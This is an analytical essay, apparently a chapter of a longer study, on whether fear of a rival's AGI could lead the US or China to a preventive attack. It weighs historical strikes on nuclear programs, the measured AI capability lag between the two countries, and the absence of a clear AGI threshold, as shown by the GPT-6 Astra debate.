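Nobody outside Iran knows how much of the program survives. On November 13, 2026, the IAEA reported that it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). That would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency had also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. It has not found that Iran diverted any of this uranium to weapons, but it can't rule that out. Iran denies that it wants a bomb.

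On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Before the attacks, inspectors had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily. By mid-November 2026, the only one they had been able to visit again was the Bushehr power plant.

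Iran is also building underground. Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition reported in November 2026 that American analysts had found a fortified mountain site being built unusually fast at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz. Its purpose is unclear, though it may be for missiles. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the country put facilities underground because the United States and Israel threatened to attack them. An attacker that wanted to strike a third time would have harder targets and know less about them.

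### Attacks that leaders considered and dropped

The American records on China are the fullest. President Kennedy worried a great deal about a Chinese bomb, and his officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities or sending in saboteurs from Taiwan. In July 1963 he had Averell Harriman, his envoy to the nuclear test ban talks in Moscow, find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would join in or at least stand aside, but Khrushchev was not interested.

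Declassified papers show why the United States decided not to attack China's nuclear program in 1964. In a State Department study that year, Robert Johnson concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify great political damage or military risks. He also doubted that the United States had found all the relevant sites, and expected that China could rebuild. That September, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, but agreed to reconsider if the two countries were already fighting for another reason. China tested its first bomb on October 16. The bomb used uranium, whereas American analysts had expected plutonium, so an attack might have concentrated on the wrong plant.

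The Soviet Union considered attacking China five years later, when China already had a small nuclear arsenal. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over a border island in March 1969, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration signaled that it would object. Far fewer Soviet records are open, so historians mostly infer what held Moscow back: China could have answered with a few nuclear weapons, a land war with such a large country might have lasted years, and the United States might have taken China's side. Some think the threat was a bluff to push China into border talks, which began that October.

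In 1994 the United States came close to attacking North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. William Perry, then defense secretary, recalled that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". American planners were confident they could destroy the reactor, but they expected North Korea to shell Seoul and start a second Korean War. According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer, Clinton received an estimate of 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first ninety days. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June, and in October the two governments signed a deal that froze the program. The deal broke down years later, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

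Less powerful states have also decided against strikes. Indira Gandhi approved a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called off the raid at the last minute. Fuhrmann attributes this partly to Indian officials' expectation that the world would condemn them. He thinks war between India and Pakistan would have been possible, perhaps likely, if she had gone ahead. Some Americans also argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, but no president ordered an attack.

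### What predicts an attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. Including the attacks that leaders dropped makes it possible to compare them with the strikes that took place. The targets were all states without nuclear weapons.

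A state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if it had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. The estimated effect of past conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is very probably real but its size is uncertain. Other researchers later reran the original code on the original data and got the same figures, which confirms the calculation but does not test the finding on new cases.

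These findings are a problem for the sceptics. The United States and China fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, China is authoritarian, and the two countries' interests diverge on many questions. All three conditions would therefore hold for an American government facing a Chinese AGI program, but only two for a Chinese government facing an American one, since the United States is a democracy. In Fuhrmann's survey, every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy.

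Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. Governments accepted serious consequences if they thought a rival's bomb was a serious enough threat. Yet Fuhrmann himself says that the severe military consequences expected from an attack helped dissuade the United States from striking the Chinese and North Korean programs. Attacks are rare, so a statistical test could easily miss an effect that shows up in the records of individual decisions. More importantly, none of the states in the study could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so the finding is weak evidence about attacks on a country that could.

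In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) applied their theory to Iran and thought an attack less likely than news coverage suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. Iran and Israel then exchanged direct strikes in April and October 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. This sequence fits their theory well, although Israel also had other reasons to think the moment was favorable.

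They also doubted that an attack would work. Some past strikes had slowed a program, but only when the target had concentrated its facilities, the attacker knew where they were, and the program depended on foreign suppliers who might pull out. Wartime bombing had a similarly mixed record. Germany lost a few months of production after the heaviest Allied raid on the Norwegian heavy water plant, in 1943. Iran had spread out its facilities, had hidden some of them before, and could rebuild with its own engineers. In 2025, American intelligence agencies estimated a delay of half a year, which is roughly what one would expect from that analysis.

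### Why the strong states escaped

The cases differ in what the target could do to its attacker, whether a great power would defend it, and whether a single strike could have destroyed the program. The entries below are rough judgments about what leaders could have known at the time.

| Target | Power to hit back | Great power likely to fight for it | One strike enough? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
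| Iraq, 1981 | Little | No | Yes, for the reactor | Struck |
| Syria, 2007 | Little | No | Yes | Struck |
| Iran, 2025 | Many missiles | No | No | Struck |
| China, 1963–64 | Large army | Doubtful | No | Dropped |
| China, 1969 | Large army, some nuclear weapons | No, but the US objected | No | Dropped |
| North Korea, 1994 | Artillery near Seoul | Possibly China | Yes, for the reactor | Dropped |

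Fear of retaliation best explains the pattern in the table. None of the three targets that could have done the most damage was struck, and North Korea was spared even though it was poor and the United States could easily have destroyed its reactor. Iran is harder to explain. More than a decade before the 2026 war, Fuhrmann wrote that American officials would have to weigh the possible closing of the Strait of Hormuz in deciding whether to attack. The United States attacked anyway, and Iran closed the strait. The prospect of heavy economic damage evidently does not always stop a government, so the sceptical case has to rest mainly on nuclear retaliation, which Iran could not threaten.

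Protection by allies explains less of this pattern than the target's own ability to fight back. Moscow sold weapons to Iraq, Syria and Iran, but it did not defend any of them when Israel or the United States bombed their nuclear sites. China had a defense treaty with North Korea in 1994, but American planners mostly considered how destructive a war with North Korea itself would be. In an AGI race, the main targets would be great powers, so it hardly matters whether a stronger protector would come to their aid.

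Feasibility alone also explains the pattern poorly. The United States held back from attacking a reactor it was sure it could destroy, yet attacked a dispersed Iranian program it could only damage. Still, doubts about finding every site weighed against attacking China in 1964, and Israel's two easy successes were each against a single building.

The most damaging objection to the sceptics' inference is that there have been very few strong states to attack. The United States built the first bomb in secret during a world war. Britain and France were American allies, and Germany and Japan later relied on American protection instead of building nuclear weapons. That leaves the Soviet Union before 1949 and China before 1964 as the only strong, hostile states whose first bomb a rival might have prevented. Nearly all the hostile states that tried to get the bomb later were weak, and this selection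 effect may largely explain why strikes have hit only weak states.

By a rough count, rivals have attacked or seriously considered attacking the nuclear programs of eight lesser powers outside wartime: Iraq, Syria, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. They struck three of the eight, or 38%. There are three comparable cases for strong targets (the United States against the Soviet Union, the United States against China, and the Soviet Union against China), and none led to a strike. But even if strong targets had faced the same 38% risk, there would have been about a 24% chance of no strikes in those three cases (0.625 × 0.625 × 0.625), so the nuclear record alone can't establish that strength protects a program.

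Sceptics can reasonably point to the weapons programs that came after the first bomb. For forty years the United States and the Soviet Union developed hydrogen bombs, intercontinental missiles and other weapons that each feared might shift the balance of power. In 1983 President Reagan announced a missile defense program that Soviet leaders thought might one day weaken their deterrent. Both were strong states with programs left to strike, and each had many opportunities, but neither bombed the other's laboratories.

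That reply strengthens the case for nuclear deterrence in particular, since both superpowers had the bomb for most of the period. It is also limited because each side usually expected to match the other's new weapon within a few years, as the Soviet Union did with the hydrogen bomb, but people who fear a war over AGI think that falling behind might be permanent.

### What an attack would buy

In the inequality for the decision to attack, w1 is the chance of national ruin that remains after an attack. The strikes on Iran suggest that w1 can stay close to w0, the chance of ruin from waiting. The frightened government in the earlier example put its risk at 50% if it waited and 20% if it attacked, so it assumed an attack would remove three-fifths of the danger. If an attack removed only one-fifth, w1 would be 40%, and adding a 5% chance of nuclear war and 4% for other costs would bring the total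 to 49%. Attacking would then be barely better than waiting and far worse than export controls and espionage, which came to 27%. The one-fifth is invented, but an attack that delays the rival by half a year is unlikely to remove much more of the danger unless the attacker can do something useful with the time.

A state six months behind in a race to AGI might be able to use a six-month delay to draw level, whereas Israel could use the half-year it gained only to hope for a deal, a change of government in Tehran or another chance to bomb. This difference makes w1 lower than the Iranian example implies. But the advantage would last only if the rival did not retaliate against the attacker's data centers. A rival strong enough to lead the race could probably do that, and the two might end up in the same order as before, with fewer data centers and a much higher risk of war. If the attacker had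 to strike again every few months to keep the rival back, it would run that risk each time.

Bombing data centers might also delay a dispersed, privately run AI effort less than bombing enrichment plants delays a nuclear program. Enrichment needs thousands of specialized centrifuges, which are hard to buy and which governments usually keep at a few guarded sites. A trained AI model is a set of files that a company can copy to another country in hours, and chips that serve customers one day can run experiments the next. Several companies may have models of similar quality, so destroying one firm's buildings would leave its competitors working, and its engineers could join them. Iran has kept 440 kg of uranium out of inspectors' sight, and a copy of a model would be much easier to hide. Governments could add to this protection through hardening, concealment and resilience, which Mueller, in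 the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists among the ways to make an attack look unlikely to succeed. The delay would be longer if the last steps to AGI required a few enormous data centers, which take a long time to build and are easy to see from space.

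## Whether a lead in AI would be large and lasting enough to fight over

Half a year's delay is worth a war only to a government that expects something terrible to happen if its rival stays ahead. Many sceptics doubt that a lead in AI would be so dangerous, because they expect AI to improve in many small steps and rivals to match each step within months. A country that fell behind could then catch up, so no single loss would make its defeat certain, and w0, the chance of ruin that leaders expect if they wait, would stay low. This argument holds only if followers catch up quickly and a lead of a few months is too short for the leader to turn it into power over other countries.

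### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of this index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and many of which are Chinese, were four months behind the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. The difference in score was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate was three months, so open-weight models are not obviously catching up.

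Two government bodies also measure the gap. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models on hacking, which has a more direct military use than most of the skills in Epoch AI's index. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results may overstate what any of these models could do to a real military. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

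| Source | What it compared | Lag behind the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models, general ability | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

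UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so its figures suggest the followers are getting closer. But two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, and UK AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that this newer Chinese model was well below the latest American ones in hacking ability. On a general ranking, Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, after American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

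Some estimates make the gap look much smaller. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported in October on a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of scores on a test called LiveBench. The best Chinese model scored 81.1 and the best American one 83.4, a gap of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. It is hard to tell from one test how far ahead in time the American model is, and harder still to tell how much power that lead would bring.

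Other evidence suggests that the gap is larger than the table implies. The forum post *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private tests, which developers cannot train for, as on public ones. American companies also use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the gap might widen to nine months. Overall, China seems to be between six months and a little over a year behind.

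Chinese companies stay this close with far less computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute also estimates, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, that Chinese companies make up half of those 13 months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. As followers, they can also buy training data cheaply once the American laboratories have paid full price for it, and skip research that the Americans have shown to be a dead end.

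This dependence makes a Chinese attack less attractive. If China stopped the American laboratories by sabotage or force, its own companies would lose the models they learn from, so China would gain less ground than the length of the delay suggests. But the dependence also gives China reason to fear being shut out. Anthropic says early evidence shows that its new safeguards cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If American companies did shut followers out, ChinaTalk's estimate implies a lead of 13 to 14 months, about twice the present one. Anthropic's account of how much China depends on American technology deserves some caution, because the company argues for tighter controls on chips and distillation, which would also protect it from Chinese competitors.

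Leaders may not respond to any of these figures. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). China has consistently trailed on tests, but many Americans still believe it is about to win.

### Turning AGI into power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that if one country reached AGI several months before the other, it would not automatically gain geopolitical dominance. It would still have to use AGI to gain wealth, power and influence, and it might sometimes fail. AGI would need to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. The paper lists five ways AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control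 over the AI itself, and political effects at home and abroad. Loss of control would probably hurt the country that reached AGI first, and so might the political effects if AGI put many of its citizens out of work.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives historical reasons to expect a lead in AI to turn into national power slowly in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the technologies that matter most, such as electricity and computers, have uses across the whole economy, so the country that gains most is the one that spreads them furthest. The usual view is that a country rises by inventing a new technology and dominating the industry that grows out of it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, with the help of many ordinary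 mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan dominated memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, which kept its lead because its businesses adopted computers more widely.

If Ding is right, reaching AGI six months early would matter much less than the decades of adoption that followed. His theory still gives some cause for worry, because a lead in adoption could last much longer than a lead in invention. A rival can copy a model in months, but training a generation of engineers takes longer. But a lead in adoption would build up slowly enough to leave time for bargaining.

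Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, make a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building products with those methods, and changing how people and organizations work. The last step is usually the slowest. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because they had to redesign their buildings and production around it.

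Recent data on companies mostly supports them. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half would be using it in a little under five years, although adoption may well speed up. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies are adopting AI much faster than factories adopted electricity, but still slowly compared with a lag of four to nine months between rivals.

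Armed forces often adopt new technology more slowly than companies do. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but by the deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller assumes that countries will need more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it widely into their economies, armed forces and top-level decisions. Fearon attributes such delays to the physics, engineering, production and training that come between an idea and its use. He suspects that AGI's most important military effect may be to make a country's arms industry far more efficient, which would require solving political and organizational problems that AGI cannot solve by itself.

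War can greatly speed up adoption. Ukraine had few small attack drones when Russia invaded in 2022, and it made more than a million in 2024. Fearon himself cites Ukraine and Azerbaijan, which used drones to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, as examples of what an early adopter can gain. A more basic weakness in the argument from slow adoption is that some uses of AI need very few adopters. An intelligence agency could use an AI hacker, or a laboratory an AI researcher, without waiting for anyone else to change how they work.

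### Why China might be content to follow

Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may have no interest in attacking American AI projects. They could let the United States invent AGI at great expense and then copy it, believing that China would put it to better use. Attacking the American laboratories would then be counterproductive, and stealing their research would be a priority. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use an AGI that belonged to a private American company.

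This would fit much of what China is doing. CNAS describes AGI as a rising priority for Beijing, but not the central goal that it is in Silicon Valley. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a strategy of using AI throughout manufacturing and collecting factory data to improve the models. American export controls do little to stop this strategy because they mainly restrict the advanced chips needed to train the best models. A government pursuing it could expect to do well even if it lost the race to AGI.

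Ding, however, has argued elsewhere that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy, so fast following may not work as well as Chinese leaders hope. The strategy would also become less attractive if American companies learned to protect their models, because a follower needs something to copy. And because this argument is about Chinese interests, we can infer little from it about what Washington would do if the United States fell behind. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which would be an American form of fast following. It also recommends an exercise to work out when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

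### Could AI research make the lead last?

People who think the risk of war is serious can reply, with good reason, that AI can help with AI research. A laboratory whose AI is good at research will get a better AI sooner, which will then be better at research, and so on. A lead of a few months might therefore grow instead of shrinking, and the leader would not have to wait for factories or armies to adopt AI.

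Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and its AI doubles its speed, while the follower continues at the old pace. After a year the leader has made two years' progress and the follower one year's, so the lead has grown from seven months to 19, measured at the old pace. But a follower on the same path should reach the same research ability seven months after the leader did and then speed up too, so it would still be seven months behind. The lag would grow only if the follower lacked something the leader had. That might be computing power, where the American advantage is about sixteenfold. Or the leader might keep its best AI inside the laboratory to do research, which would leave followers nothing to learn from.

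AI laboratories report that their models are rapidly taking on more of their research and development. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to Help Net Security, more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a human to intervene.

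None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. If AI writes most of a laboratory's code but researchers still wait weeks for an experiment to finish, research there may not be much faster. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found this kind of bottleneck in ordinary software, where AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30% (described by MIT Sloan, September 2026). *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

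A strong feedback loop should also show up as faster progress. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear sign of speeding up. This is the best evidence that the loop is still weak, but any gain from the work that Claude led in August would mostly appear in models released later. Steady progress could also hide a real speed-up if research is getting harder at the same time. So far the evidence shows AI taking over much of the engineering in AI research without making the leader's advantage last longer. The increase from under 1% to 26% in half a year is still a good reason to keep checking.

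### How a steady lag becomes a wider gap

Even without a feedback loop, a lag that stays constant in time can become a growing gap in ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in the time it would take a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, says that time horizons in software engineering double about every four months. METR's own estimate in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) was 89 days for the period since 2024. The leader's horizon is longer than the follower's by a factor of 2^(lag ÷ doubling time), which gives these results:

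| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 2.6 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 5.3 times |
| 13 months | 9.5 times | 22 times |

Suppose the leader's AI can do tasks that take a human 16 hours, the follower's can do tasks that take 8, and both figures double every four months. A year later they are 128 and 64 hours. The leader is still four months ahead, and its AI still handles tasks twice as long, but the gap in task length has grown from 8 hours to 64.

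The military value of a lead depends on how the AI is used. For many tasks, the AI only has to be good enough to do the job. If planning supply convoys takes a human two days, an AI that can handle two-month projects may not plan convoys much better than one limited to shorter projects. The follower gets the same ability four months later, probably before either army has made much use of it. The size of the gap matters more when two AI systems work directly against each other. An AI that can carry out a month-long hacking operation might get past defences designed by an AI that can only manage a week's work.

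Fearon takes seriously the possibility that AI could give one state a large military lead. A state whose AI could find every intrusion into its own military networks while disabling its enemy's command and communications could fight conventional wars much more effectively, at least for a while, though he does not know whether such AI is realistic. He also thinks a state that wanted to change borders could use better AI targeting to seize territory, for example if China tried to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Once both sides have AGI, he expects defenders to benefit more, because attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire.

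Losing influence over Taiwan would be a serious defeat for the United States, but it would not ruin the country. A short lead in AI might therefore make a limited war more tempting for the leader without giving the follower much reason to start a preventive war. For comparison, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, a much longer lead than anyone now has in AI, and it had already used them in war. The Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The United States had few bombs at first, so a country with millions of copies of an AGI might be able to do more with its lead. But its rivals could threaten it with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do to the United States before 1949.

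The frightened government in the earlier example put w0 at 50%. It might get that figure by multiplying a 90% chance that its rival would keep its lead long enough to use it, a 70% chance that using it would put other countries at the rival's mercy, and an 80% chance that the rival would then ruin them (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50). A government that expected others to catch up quickly and AI to be adopted slowly might put the same chances at 30%, 20% and 50%, making w0 only 3%. An attack with a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war would then be a bad choice even if it removed the danger completely.

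Suppose the second government becomes convinced that AI research will make the lead last and raises its first estimate from 30% to 90%, which raises its w0 to 9%. With the earlier figures of 5% for nuclear war and 4% for other costs, an attack would break even only if it removed all of the danger, and the strikes on Iran suggest it would remove much less. This government would have a good reason to attack only if the lead were overwhelming as well as lasting.

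## Whether there would be a visible moment to act on

A government that expected its rival to gain an overwhelming and lasting lead would still have to decide when to attack. War is destructive whenever it starts, so leaders tend to put it off while they think they can still attack later. The delay usually ends with a trigger, an observable event that convinces them they must act now or never. Sceptics argue that AGI would probably arrive without one, so leaders who feared a rival's AGI might never face a moment when they had to choose.

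### What a nuclear test shows

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Within a week an American weather plane had collected radioactive debris over the Pacific, and on September 23 President Truman announced the test. Seismic stations around the world now detect underground explosions, so testing a bomb in secret is very hard. A successful test also leaves little doubt that the country can build a bomb.

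The contrast between nuclear weapons and AGI is less sharp than it looks. South Africa built six nuclear bombs without openly testing any, and experts still disagree about whether a flash that an American satellite detected far south of Africa in 1979 was a nuclear test. A test also probably comes too late for a preventive attack. Leaders worry about earlier deadlines. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 partly because it expected the reactor to start running within months, after which bombing it could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

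Leaders can also let a clear deadline pass. In August 1964, American intelligence analysts concluded from satellite photographs that a Chinese test site could be ready in about two months. President Johnson still decided not to attack. The warning led his government to consider an attack, but it did not make one look worthwhile.

Unlike a nuclear weapons program, an AGI project has no test site to photograph and no reactor waiting for fuel. Its goal is also vague. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes superintelligence as a system that exceeds human abilities in all strategically important domains. No single test could confirm that a system had reached that level. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly criticizes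 national security officials who picture a sprint to a clear finish line, and compares the competition to a marathon in which countries spread AI through their economies.

### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the press conference, its president, Greg Brockman, talked about people looking back and asking when AGI was created, and said, "I think it might be about this model". OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The company's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

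Much of the argument was about a test called ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI into simple game-like environments without instructions. The AI has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. People can solve all of the environments. The nonprofit that runs the test published two scores for Astra in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, because it had connected the model to the test with two different pieces of software, known as harnesses:

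- With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. This setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, so that models from different companies face the same conditions.
- With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 99.9%. This setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, but with the adapter it never scored below 96.7%. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, but a rival government should care more about the adapter score, because an army would use the model with whatever software made it work best.

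The most widely shared figure compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so some of the apparent leap came from the software around the model. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness against Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how much the setup affected Sol's scores.

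ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the test, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's environments have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of what people deal with in real life. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, agreed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the result impressive but expected many problems with open-ended tasks.

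Other test results were less favorable to Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored no higher than Sol on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and ranked below it on workplace tasks. OpenAI also changed some of its figures. It revised its rate for how often Astra makes things up from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. A draft sent to journalists before the launch gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, which later became 99.9%. The second change may be innocent, since both scores appear in ARC Prize's results for different amounts of reasoning. At the end of October, the news site EconoTimes (2026) still treated whether Astra met OpenAI's own definition of AGI as an open question.

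OpenAI and Microsoft had already tried to make AGI a legal trigger. Under terms it announced in October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel verified that it had built AGI. In April 2026 the two companies replaced that condition with a fixed date, agreeing that the payments would run through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's progress. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

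### How governments reacted

No government appears to have treated Astra as the arrival of AGI. On September 29, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the start of a new era. But the order did not announce a breakthrough. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now, though the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition. Because of the change, a Chinese analyst can no longer infer anything about American technology from an American official's use of the term "super intelligence".

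The United States and China also agreed that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Another difficulty, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, is that Washington relies on private companies to assess their own models. If the American government can't easily judge what its companies have built, Chinese intelligence will have even more trouble doing so.

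The calm reaction is only weak evidence about the future, because few people thought Astra gave the United States a decisive advantage. But the episode suggests how AGI might arrive. A company executive made a claim, experts argued about test conditions, and eight weeks later the question was still open. A government waiting for proof that its rival had AGI would have found nothing in those weeks that forced it to act.

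### What a rival could watch instead

Governments can track the inputs to AI and some of its results without waiting for anyone to declare AGI, though all of these signs are ambiguous.

| Indicator | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center construction | How much computing power a country will soon have | What the computers are for, and better methods that need fewer of them |
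| Chip purchases | Plans to expand, often before construction starts | Smuggled chips, computers rented abroad, and how many chips AGI needs |
| Staff movements | New projects and a turn to secrecy | Whether a project is succeeding |
| Published tests | Roughly what released models can do | Models that companies keep to themselves |
| Automated research | Whether progress might soon speed up | Almost everything the companies do not report |

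Data centers are the easiest part of AI development to see. Satellites can photograph their cooling equipment and power lines, and construction usually takes a year or more. But a company can use the same building to train a new model or to serve its customers. The size of the building can also be a misleading sign of progress, because better methods can reduce the number of chips a company needs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, although it had far fewer chips than its American competitors.

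Chip purchases would make a good trigger if anyone knew how many chips AGI required, since a government could then set the limit just below that number. In *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI list the computing needed to reach key thresholds among the main unknowns, and they connect this uncertainty to racing and preemption. They interviewed senior American national security figures for the paper, including the retired general Jack Shanahan, who said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

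Staff movements can reveal a secret project, and so can a halt in publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed correctly that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, but he could not tell how far they had got. In AI, ordinary commercial rivalry creates many false alarms. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each to join its new superintelligence team, and a foreign spy could have mistaken the hiring for a sign that a breakthrough was near.

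Published tests cover only what a company chooses to release. In November 2026, rumors spread for two weeks that an AI had secretly broken widely used encryption. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), Anthropic then reported that an internal version of its Claude model had found a theoretical way for a future quantum computer to attack two newer encryption standards. Outside cryptographers said the attack was useless in practice because it would need far more than 2^1000 operations, a number with over 300 digits.

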